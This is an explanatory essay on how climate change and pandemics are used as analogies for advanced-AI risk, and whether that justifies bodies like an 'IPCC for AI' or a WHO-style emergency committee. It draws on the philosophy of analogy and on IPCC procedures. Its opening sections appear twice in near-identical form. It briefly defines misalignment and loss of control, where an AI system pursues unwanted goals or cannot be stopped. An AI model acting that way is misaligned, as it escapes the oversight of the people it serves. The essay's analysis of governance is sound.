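# Climate change and pandemics as analogies for AI risk, and the global bodies they are used to justify

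## The comparison and the argument built on it

Since at least 2023, scientists, company heads and government leaders have compared the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with climate change and with pandemics. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many who draw the comparison also propose an intergovernmental body for AI, an organisation whose members are states and whose mandate comes from them, though one can accept the comparison without supporting such a body. The usual model from climate is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The usual model from pandemics is the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, with its International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report disease events that may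 cross borders.

The risks at issue are misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is when a person, group or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. Accidents are unintended, and happen when complex systems interact in ways their builders did not expect. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey (Grey and Segerie, 2025), divides the risks slightly differently, into misuse, "misalignment", where a system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, and "systemic" risks such as the concentration of power. It treats accidents as something that makes all the others worse. It calls a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and existential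 if it would permanently end humanity's prospects, by extinction or otherwise. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), a 40-member body that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The warning covers both misuse and loss of control.

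### The comparison in use

The best-known version of the comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't propose how to do this. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta signed. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice worries about severe risks and to show experts how many others shared them.

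Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went further in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day as the statement. He said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard in the same way. He added that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and should make the same effort again.

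In October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that the world must treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis and could not afford to delay. He said oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had recently made much the same suggestion, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Hassabis also complained that governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate, and he wanted AI equivalents of CERN (the European physics laboratory) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Later retellings tend to omit his caveat, quoted in Slashdot's *AI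 Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023), that none of the regulatory analogies was "directly applicable" to AI, though existing institutions held "valuable lessons".

By 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was making the comparison. On 16 September, in his last months in office, he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half of his remarks to AI. He called global cooperation "indispensable" and argued that voluntary pauses in AI development will fail if only a few countries observe them, according to a UN news service report reprinted by Global Issues as *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Five days later he welcomed a call by the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway for UN members to "explore creating an international institution"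 that could set standards, enable verification (checking by inspection or measurement that parties do what they agreed to do) and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability. Asianet Newsable (2026) lists leaders and senior officials from some eighteen other countries among the call's backers. In his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight", as Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reports.

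### Four claims that share one comparison

People use comparisons like these to claim at least four different things, and they often make several of the claims in one interview:

- AI deserves the same priority as climate change or pandemics.
- States have cooperated against a global danger before, so they can do it again.
- AI should have a copy of a particular body.
- Governments should avoid a particular failure.

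Hassabis argued that AI risk should be taken as seriously as climate change, that it needs a body like the IPCC, and that the world should not repeat its delay on climate. Hendrycks cited nuclear war to show that cooperation was possible, and COVID-19 as a warning. The one-sentence statement committed its signatories only to the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

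That claim does not support any institution by itself, because it concerns how much attention and money a problem should get relative to others, not how to spend them. Even if every government accepted the 2023 statement, each would still have to choose between domestic licensing, liability law, more safety research, a treaty and a scientific panel. The statement gives pandemics and nuclear war the same rank, yet states deal with pandemics partly by reporting outbreaks to the WHO, and with nuclear weapons partly by letting inspectors into their facilities. Guterres's list also includes deepening inequality, and it would be odd to conclude from this that inequality needs an emergency committee. The shared rank can also be disputed. Rafizadeh, in *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’*, argues that each of the three needs its own examination, because "existential" should mean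 a threat that could permanently halt humanity's progress, not just severely disrupt it.

Someone who favours an institution can reply that priority still matters, because states fund and obey international bodies only when they take the problem seriously. That is true, but it justifies joint action only if no state can deal with the problem alone. Guterres adds this premise when he argues that isolated pauses will not work. Together, the two premises support some kind of cooperation, but they give no reason to prefer a panel to a treaty, or a treaty to a hotline.

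A comparison needs less similarity when it is used only to show that cooperation has happened before. One success, even against a very different danger, disproves the claim that states never cooperate against a shared danger, though it does not show how likely another success is. A past failure can also provide a useful warning despite large differences, if we know what caused it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many researchers use the analogy for purposes that do not depend on close similarity. They borrow its concepts, take warnings from what went wrong, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz offers this as a reply to critics, who often dismiss the analogy because the two technologies differ so much. Finding out that a successful nuclear policy would probably not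 work for AI is itself a lesson. Hatz agrees, however, that transferring a policy directly would require close similarity.

Hassabis offered climate change as both a model and a warning for AI, but the IPCC had existed for 35 years when he complained that governments had been too slow. Whatever the panel achieved, it did not prevent the delay. Anyone who wants a similar panel for AI to avoid a similar delay has to explain what else would be different this time.

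### The argument for copying a body

The claim that AI should have a copy of an existing body is the most demanding of the four, and it is the one on which the institutional proposals depend. Written out, it has four premises:

1. AI risk is like the source case in the features that made the body useful there.
2. The body made a difference in the source case.
3. No difference between the two cases cancels the benefit.
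4. The copy is better than the available alternatives.

Philosophers use "source case" for the known case one reasons from, here climate change or pandemics, and "target case" for the case one reasons to, here AI. If all four premises hold, there is a good reason to build an AI body modeled on the one in the source case. If any premise fails, an AI body might still be a good idea, but its supporters will have to argue for it on other grounds.

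The wording of premise 1 matters. Climate change and AI both cross borders and involve powerful companies, and scientists raised the alarm early about both. Such similarities could be cited equally well in support of a scientific panel, a carbon-style tax on computing or a compensation fund. Premise 2 is a claim about what would have happened without the body, so supporting it takes more than evidence that the body was busy or respected.

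Philosophers of science have studied what separates a strong analogy from a weak one, mostly using examples from physics and biology. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha gives the basic form of an argument by analogy: the source and target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and sometimes the similarities barely support it. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid concluded that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons.

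Bartha explains why counting similarities, the natural way to judge such an argument, fails. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should infer from this that congruent line segments do too. The similarity is real, but it adds no support because it has nothing to do with the conclusion.

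A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes it somewhat plausible that Mars has had simple life. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument for life there is weaker because cold is bad for life. The same can happen when AI is compared to climate change. With both, a country that holds back bears the loss while others share the benefit, which is a reason to expect an AI body to run into the troubles that climate bodies have had.

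Most later writers start from Mary Hesse's 1966 account, which represents an analogy as a table with one column for each case. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, and vertical relations are connections within a column, such as cause and effect. Hesse set three requirements for an acceptable analogy: the cases share observable properties, the vertical relations are causal, and nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source. Physicists, for example, developed the theory of heat conduction with the help of an analogy to flowing fluid. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

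Bartha thinks Hesse's three requirements are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity of his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. The prediction was reasonable even though he had no causal theory connecting those properties to the attraction. Which properties count as essential also depends on what one wants to conclude. Bartha therefore replaces Hesse's requirements with two of his own. The first, the "prior association", is a clear connection within the source case between the known similarities and the feature one hopes to carry over. The second, the "potential for generalization", requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

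These conditions apply quite directly here. For a body that collects disease reports, the prior association is roughly that an outbreak starts in one place, it can spread to others, early notice gives those places time to prepare, and a duty to report makes early notice more likely. Each of these steps is a critical feature, but the number of deaths and the fact that the threat is global in some general sense are not among them. To test the analogy with AI, one checks each step for something that AI lacks. Premises 1 and 2 state the prior association, and premise 3 states the potential for generalization. Premise 4 has no counterpart in the philosophical literature, because a prediction about lightning does not compete with other plans for the same money and diplomatic effort.

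How much support an analogy must provide depends on what the speaker is arguing for. Bartha distinguishes arguments meant to show that a conclusion is probable from arguments meant only to show that it is worth investigating. Guterres endorsed the wording "explore creating an international institution", which needs only the second kind of argument, so a modest analogy can justify it. Hassabis makes an equally modest claim when he speaks of valuable lessons. A treaty that lets inspectors into company laboratories would need much stronger support.

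John Norton, another philosopher whom Bartha discusses, raises a more radical objection to this way of arguing. He holds that no general rule makes analogies work, and that each one is justified by particular facts about the case at hand. If he is right, anyone who knows enough about AI to check premise 3 could perhaps drop the analogy and argue directly from the facts about AI. I find this persuasive for premises 1 and 3.

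## The comparison and the argument built on it

Since at least 2023, scientists, company heads and government leaders have compared the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with those of climate change and pandemics. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many who draw the comparison also propose an intergovernmental body for AI, meaning an organisation whose members are states and whose mandate comes from them, though one can accept the comparison without supporting such a body. The usual model from climate change is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The usual model from pandemics is the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, with its International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report disease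 events that may cross borders.

The risks at issue are misuse, accidents and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. Accidents are unintended and happen when complex systems interact in ways their builders did not expect. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, groups the risks slightly differently, as misuse, "misalignment", where a system pursues goals that conflict with what people wanted, and "systemic" risks such as the concentration of power. It treats accidents as something that makes all the other risks worse. It calls a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery,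 and existential if it would permanently end humanity's prospects, by extinction or otherwise. In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), a 40-member body that the General Assembly set up in August 2025, warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. This wording covers both misuse and loss of control.

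### The comparison in use

The best-known version of the comparison is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no proposal for an institution. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. No leader from Meta signed. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice worries about severe risks, and to let experts see how many others shared them.

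Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went further in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued the same day as the statement. He said that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI would not catch people off guard. He added that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and should make the same effort again.

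In October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the Guardian that the world must treat AI risk as seriously as the climate crisis and act without delay. He complained that governments had taken too long to coordinate on climate. *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023) reports his suggestion that oversight could start with a body similar to the IPCC. Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had recently suggested much the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Hassabis also wanted AI equivalents of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. But he said that none of the regulatory analogies was "directly applicable"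 to AI, though existing institutions held "valuable lessons", according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023).

By 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was making the comparison. On 16 September, in his last months in office, he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half of his remarks to AI. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), reprinted from the UN's news service, quotes him calling global cooperation "indispensable" and reports his argument that voluntary pauses in AI development will fail if only a few countries observe them. Five days later he welcomed a call by the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards,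 enable verification (checking by inspection or measurement that parties keep their commitments) and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable (2026) lists leaders and senior officials from eighteen other countries among the call's backers. In his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight", as Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reports.

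### Four claims that share one comparison

People use comparisons like these to claim at least four different things, and they often make several of the claims in one interview:

- AI deserves the same priority as climate change or pandemics.
- States have cooperated against a global danger before, so they can do it again.
- AI should have a copy of a particular body.
- Governments should avoid a particular failure.

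Hassabis asked the world to take AI risk as seriously as climate change, create a body like the IPCC, and avoid repeating the delay in responding to climate change. Hendrycks used nuclear war as evidence that cooperation was possible and COVID-19 as a warning. The one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk" commits its signatories only to the claim that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

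That claim does not by itself support any institution. A priority is a judgment about how much attention and money a problem should get relative to others, and an institution is one of many ways to use them. Even if every government accepted the 2023 statement, the ranking would not help them choose between domestic licensing, liability law, more safety research, a treaty and a scientific panel. The statement gives pandemics and nuclear war the same rank, yet states deal with pandemics partly by reporting outbreaks to the WHO, and with nuclear weapons partly by letting inspectors into their facilities. Guterres's list includes deepening inequality, but that is not a reason to create an emergency committee for it. Even the shared rank is open to argument. In *Addressing Guterres' triad of 'existential threats'*, Rafizadeh thinks each of the three needs its own examination, because "existential"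 should mean a threat that could permanently halt humanity's progress, which is more than severe disruption.

Supporters of an international body can reply that priority still matters, because states are unlikely to fund or obey such a body unless they take the problem seriously. That seems right, but it supports joint action only if no state can deal with the problem alone. Guterres makes this further claim when he argues that isolated pauses will not work. Together these claims support some form of cooperation, but they do not show that a panel is better than a treaty, or a treaty better than a hotline.

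An analogy can rest on less similarity when it is used only to show that cooperation has happened before. A single success, even against a very different danger, refutes the claim that states never cooperate against a shared danger, though it does not show how likely a second success is. A past failure can also be a useful warning despite large differences, if we know what caused it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found something similar in a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many researchers use the nuclear analogy for purposes that do not depend on close similarity: they borrow its concepts, take warnings from what went wrong, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz makes this point in reply to critics, who often dismiss the analogy because the two technologies differ so much. Finding out that a successful nuclear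 policy would probably not work for AI is itself a lesson. Hatz accepts that the cases would have to be closely similar to justify transferring a policy directly.

Hassabis offered climate change both as a model and as a warning, but the IPCC had existed for 35 years when he complained that governments had been too slow. Whatever the panel achieved, it did not prevent the delay. Anyone who wants a similar panel for AI to avoid a similar delay has to explain what else would be different.

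### The argument for copying a body

The claim that AI should have a copy of an existing body is the most demanding of the four. Written out, the argument for it has four premises:

1. AI risk is like the source case in the features that made the body useful there.
2. The body made a difference in the source case.
3. No difference between the two cases cancels the benefit.
4. The copy is better than the available alternatives.

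The "source case" is the known case one reasons from, here climate change or pandemics, and the "target case" is the case one reasons to, here AI. If all four premises hold, there is a good reason to build an AI body modelled on the one for the source case. If any premise fails, an AI body might still be a good idea, but its supporters will have to argue for it on other grounds.

The wording of premise 1 matters because general similarities between climate change and AI don't favor one proposal over another. Both cross borders, both involve powerful companies, and scientists have warned about both, but those facts would support a scientific panel, a tax or a compensation fund equally well. Premise 2 is a claim about what would have happened without the body, so supporting it takes more than evidence that the body was busy or respected.

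Philosophers of science have studied what makes an analogy strong or weak, mostly using examples from the sciences and mathematics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha describes the basic form of an argument from analogy. The source and target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and sometimes the similarities barely support it. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons.

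Bartha explains why counting similarities, though natural, fails as a way to judge an argument from analogy. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with gathering.

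A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes it somewhat plausible that Mars has had simple life. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold is bad for life, so the closer match gives the weaker argument. The same can happen with AI and climate change. In both cases, a country that holds back bears the burden while others share the benefit. This similarity is a reason to expect an AI body to run into the troubles that climate bodies have had.

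In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse represented an analogy as a table with one column for each case. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns, and vertical relations are the connections within a column, such as cause and effect. She set three requirements: the cases must share observable properties, the vertical relations must be causal, and no essential property or causal relation of the source can be known to be missing from the target. Physicists, for instance, developed the theory of heat conduction using an analogy with a fluid, whose total amount stays the same as it flows. When they discovered that heat is not conserved in this way, the analogy failed Hesse's third requirement, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

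Bartha thinks these requirements are broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His prediction was reasonable even though he had no causal theory connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth. Which properties count as essential also depends on what one wants to conclude. Bartha replaces Hesse's three conditions with two. The first, "prior association", requires a clear connection, within the source case, between the known similarities and the feature one hopes to carry over. The second, "potential for generalization", requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

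These conditions apply quite directly here. For a body that collects disease reports, the prior association is roughly that an outbreak starts in one place and can spread to others, early notice gives the others time to prepare, and a duty to report makes early notice more likely. Each link in this chain is a critical feature, but the number of deaths and the general fact that the threat is global are not. To test the analogy with AI, one checks whether AI lacks any of these links. Premises 1 and 2 together state the prior association, and premise 3 states the potential for generalization. Premise 4 has no counterpart in Bartha's conditions, because a prediction about lightning does not compete with other plans for the same money and diplomatic effort.

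How much support an analogy must provide depends on what the speaker wants to justify. Bartha distinguishes arguments meant to show that a conclusion is probable from those meant only to show that it is worth investigating. The wording Guterres endorsed, "explore creating an international institution", is a call only for investigation, so a modest analogy can justify it. Hassabis's talk of valuable lessons is equally modest. A treaty that lets inspectors into company laboratories would need much more support.

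John Norton, another philosopher Bartha discusses, has a more radical objection. He holds that no general rule makes analogies work, and that particular facts about the case at hand justify each one. If he is right, anyone who knows enough about AI to check premise 3 could perhaps argue directly from those facts without the analogy. This is harder for premise 2 because the AI bodies are too new to have much of a record. Most evidence on whether states fund such bodies, report to them honestly and follow their advice comes from other fields.

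### How policymakers choose their analogies

People under pressure seldom work through the premises of an argument. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied how American leaders reasoned about Vietnam in 1965 by comparing it with the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. He argues that leaders use analogies to process information and reach decisions, as well as to justify decisions they have already made. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* summarises his idea as leaders using historical examples to understand a new situation, evaluate it and predict where an action would lead. A bad analogy can therefore distort leaders' predictions as well as their public justifications.

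Leaders often go wrong when they choose an analogy, because they pick a past case, in Khong's words, "on the basis of superficial similarities". *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021), which applies Khong's account to the Obama administration's thinking about Afghanistan, identifies this habit as the representativeness heuristic. It also points to the availability heuristic, the tendency to use whatever comes easily to mind. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to describe how politicians rely on their own experience, the events that marked their generation, and the last war. Mumford is also more suspicious of motives than Khong. He argues that since the start of the "War on Terror", politicians have increasingly picked analogies to justify a policy on ideological grounds. He grants that the practice is older. During the Suez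 crisis, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Eisenhower comparing Nasser's seizure of the canal with Hitler's early moves, hoping to win American support for military action.

Both worries apply to AI. The 2023 statement appeared when COVID-19 was the global emergency everyone remembered, which fits Jervis's pattern of drawing analogies from the last major event. The pandemic comparison may still be right, but its popularity is poor evidence for it. The worry about motives applies because a company head who proposes a scientific panel is proposing a body that would advise governments and leave companies free to carry on. But Hassabis also wanted an equivalent of the IAEA, which would be much less convenient for Google.

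Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how such comparisons affect AI policy. It surveys 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "weapon" to "the new electricity", and traces their influence from a technology's invention through research and policymaking to the courts. Calling AI a product, for example, makes product-safety law look like the obvious tool, even though that law may miss risks that arise during development. The effect of such framing is easy to overstate. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures than those who read about it as a "beast", but most participants in both groups still favoured law and order.

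His remark about institutions is the most relevant to the four premises. He argues that when somebody proposes "an IPCC for AI" or "an IAEA for AI", the name implies an analogy between AI and the original body's subject. The analogy affects which of AI's problems people think need global governance, whether they think a new organisation is necessary, and whether they think states could set one up. The listener has then more or less accepted premise 1 before anyone has argued for it. Maas does not want policymakers to give up analogies, and doubts that they could. In his view no metaphor is simply wrong, but some suit a given purpose better than others. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, reports his advice that policymakers choose metaphors with care.

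### Sorting the bodies by what they do

"The climate model" can mean the IPCC, which assesses research, or the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty under which states negotiate. Copies of the two would be very different, so it is better to sort international bodies by function than by subject.

| Function | Existing example | What states have to contribute | AI counterpart |
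|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | IPCC | Experts, and agreement on a text | UN AI Panel |
| Convening states | UNFCCC | Attendance and willingness to bargain | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Warning and responding | WHO, under the IHR | Prompt reports of events on their own territory | The US-China notification mechanism that Washington proposed in September 2026 |
| Setting and verifying rules | IAEA | Access for inspectors | The institution in the Finnish-Norwegian call |

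Writers on AI governance have used similar divisions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Commission on Frontier AI" that would bring experts together to build scientific consensus. It gives three possible models for the commission: the IPCC, the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, and the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) separates building consensus from setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance and giving states reasons to comply. The Finnish-Norwegian proposal, by contrast, would have a single institution set standards, enable verification and bring states together.

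The contributions in the third column get harder to obtain further down the table. A government gives up much more by admitting inspectors than by sending experts to a panel. The four premises therefore have to be judged separately for each function, and a good record in one function is weak evidence about another. If the IPCC has assessed evidence well, that supports an assessment body for AI but not a duty to report incidents. For inspections, in the bottom row, proponents generally turn to nuclear models rather than climate or health ones. Hatz notes that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic AI risk.

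### An emergency committee for AI

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) matches gaps in AI governance with existing bodies that could serve as models. One gap is the lack of any capacity to respond to extreme emergencies that single countries cannot manage. The paper's model for filling it is the IHR Emergency Committee, a group of experts who advise the WHO's Director-General on whether to declare an international health emergency.

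Premise 1 holds for some AI risks. The committee is useful because an outbreak can start in one country and spread to others, which have some time to act if they are warned early. An AI-driven cyberattack that moves from network to network might have those features, but a faulty hiring system does not. The people it harms need a regulator or a court.

To establish premise 2, one would have to show that the committee's advice led governments to act sooner or better than they otherwise would have. COVID-19 is the obvious test, and a hard one.

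The proposal has most difficulty with premise 3. The paper envisages rapid multinational protocols for suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. The WHO committee has no comparable powers. It advises the Director-General, who makes recommendations that governments can choose whether to follow. Even a perfect record for the committee would be evidence for expert advice in an emergency, not for the power to halt a model. The risks also differ. After an epidemic, governments can revise their rules before the next one. Grey and Segerie argue that existential risks call for prevention because nobody gets to learn from the failure. If they are right, an alarm that sounds after people have lost control of a system may come too late to help.

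The remaining premise, premise 4, concerns the alternatives. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a mechanism for the US and Chinese governments to notify each other of AI incidents with national security implications. According to Rafizadeh, the United States has the large majority of the world's top-tier computing power, with China a distant second. A channel between them would therefore cover much of the frontier, and it would need no new organisation. But every other country would depend on Washington and Beijing to pass on the warning.

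## What the IPCC does and what it has achieved

Applied to climate change, premise 2 is that governments acted differently because the IPCC existed. The strength of the evidence depends on what counts as acting differently. There is good evidence that the panel gave governments an agreed account of the science, some that it influenced the treaties they signed, and very little that it lowered emissions.

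Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, hundreds of scientists, mostly unpaid, review published research, and the panel's member governments, now 195, endorse the result. The panel did not create the scientific consensus on warming. Scientific conferences were already issuing strong consensus statements in the mid-1980s, before the panel existed, according to Pearce and Mahony (2023), a case study of whether other fields could copy the IPCC.

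### One assessment from start to finish

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), an assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where selected experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget, which gives them influence before the writing begins. According to De Pryck's *Governmental approval*, governments have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to divert attention from the main drivers of climate change.

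Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected leaders of three working groups choose among them. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III ways to limit emissions. When choosing authors, the leaders have to balance scientific views, regions, gender and experience. Each author team should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more.

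IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research and must describe competing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to review the second. Each chapter also has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so outsiders can check how the authors dealt with an objection.

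Finally, government delegates and authors meet to approve, line by line, the "summary for policymakers", the only part most people read. The authors are there to make sure that changes stay consistent with the full report (IPCC factsheet, 2021). Governments accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its wording. The IPCC's principles require governments to make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, to have the differing views explained.

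In a 2010 statement, the IPCC listed this approval as one of four safeguards that keep its reports faithful to the science, along with balanced author teams, full coverage of the literature and two rounds of monitored review. Approval plausibly guards against false statements, because governments with opposed interests are unlikely to let a one-sided claim through, and the authors can object too. It protects much less well against omission. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* describes how delegates in 2014 could not agree on material about differences in emissions between countries and removed it as time ran out. A government that cannot get a sound finding reworded may still get it dropped by withholding agreement until the meeting has to end. Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), by a researcher who has followed the panel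 for 15 years, reports that such negotiations have led to whole sections being deleted and to open conflict between scientists and delegates.

### Uncertainty and neutrality

IPCC reports use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high, depending on how strong and consistent the evidence is. When authors can estimate a probability, they use a likelihood term. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "extremely likely" at least 95%.

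The panel's statements about the cause of recent warming show how it uses this vocabulary. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 it raised this to very likely. In 2013 it found it extremely likely that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the middle of the 20th century, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. A minister with no scientific training could see from the terms alone that the evidence was getting stronger. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that a large AI conference learn from the IPCC. He values the scale for another reason, which is that it lets authors who disagree report their uncertainty honestly instead of forcing a consensus.

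The other constraint on wording is that reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", a phrase from the panel's principles quoted by its chair, Skea (2025). They may deal with scientific, technical and economic questions that bear on a policy. For example, a report can estimate how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 1.5°C, and what that would cost, but it cannot tell governments to make those cuts.

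This line is hard to hold. Mahony's *Policy relevance and neutrality* reviews research on how the panel has tried to do so, and suggests that disputes over the boundary have been part of every controversy in its history. A current example appears in Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), where India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, objects that the models behind the panel's emissions scenarios give too little weight to rich countries' historical emissions and poor countries' need to develop. A model that minimises the cost of cutting emissions may place many of the cuts in poorer countries. That result can favour one side in a negotiation over who should cut first, even if the modellers recommend nothing.

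### Did the reports lead to the treaties?

Most major UN climate agreements followed an IPCC assessment within about two years. The report dates and schedules below come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff over the next set of reports.

| Assessment | Main reports | Time taken to agree their schedule | UN milestone that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1990 | 7 months | Climate convention (UNFCCC), 1992 |
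| Second | 1995 | 1 year 4 months | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| Third | 2001 | 1 year 1 month | Kyoto Protocol enters into force, 2005 |
| Fourth | 2007 | 1 year 8 months | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 (not binding) |
| Fifth | 2013–14 | 1 year 5 months | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| Sixth | 2021–22 | 1 year 11 months | First global stocktake, 2023 |
| Seventh | Undecided | Over 3 years so far | Second global stocktake, 2028 |

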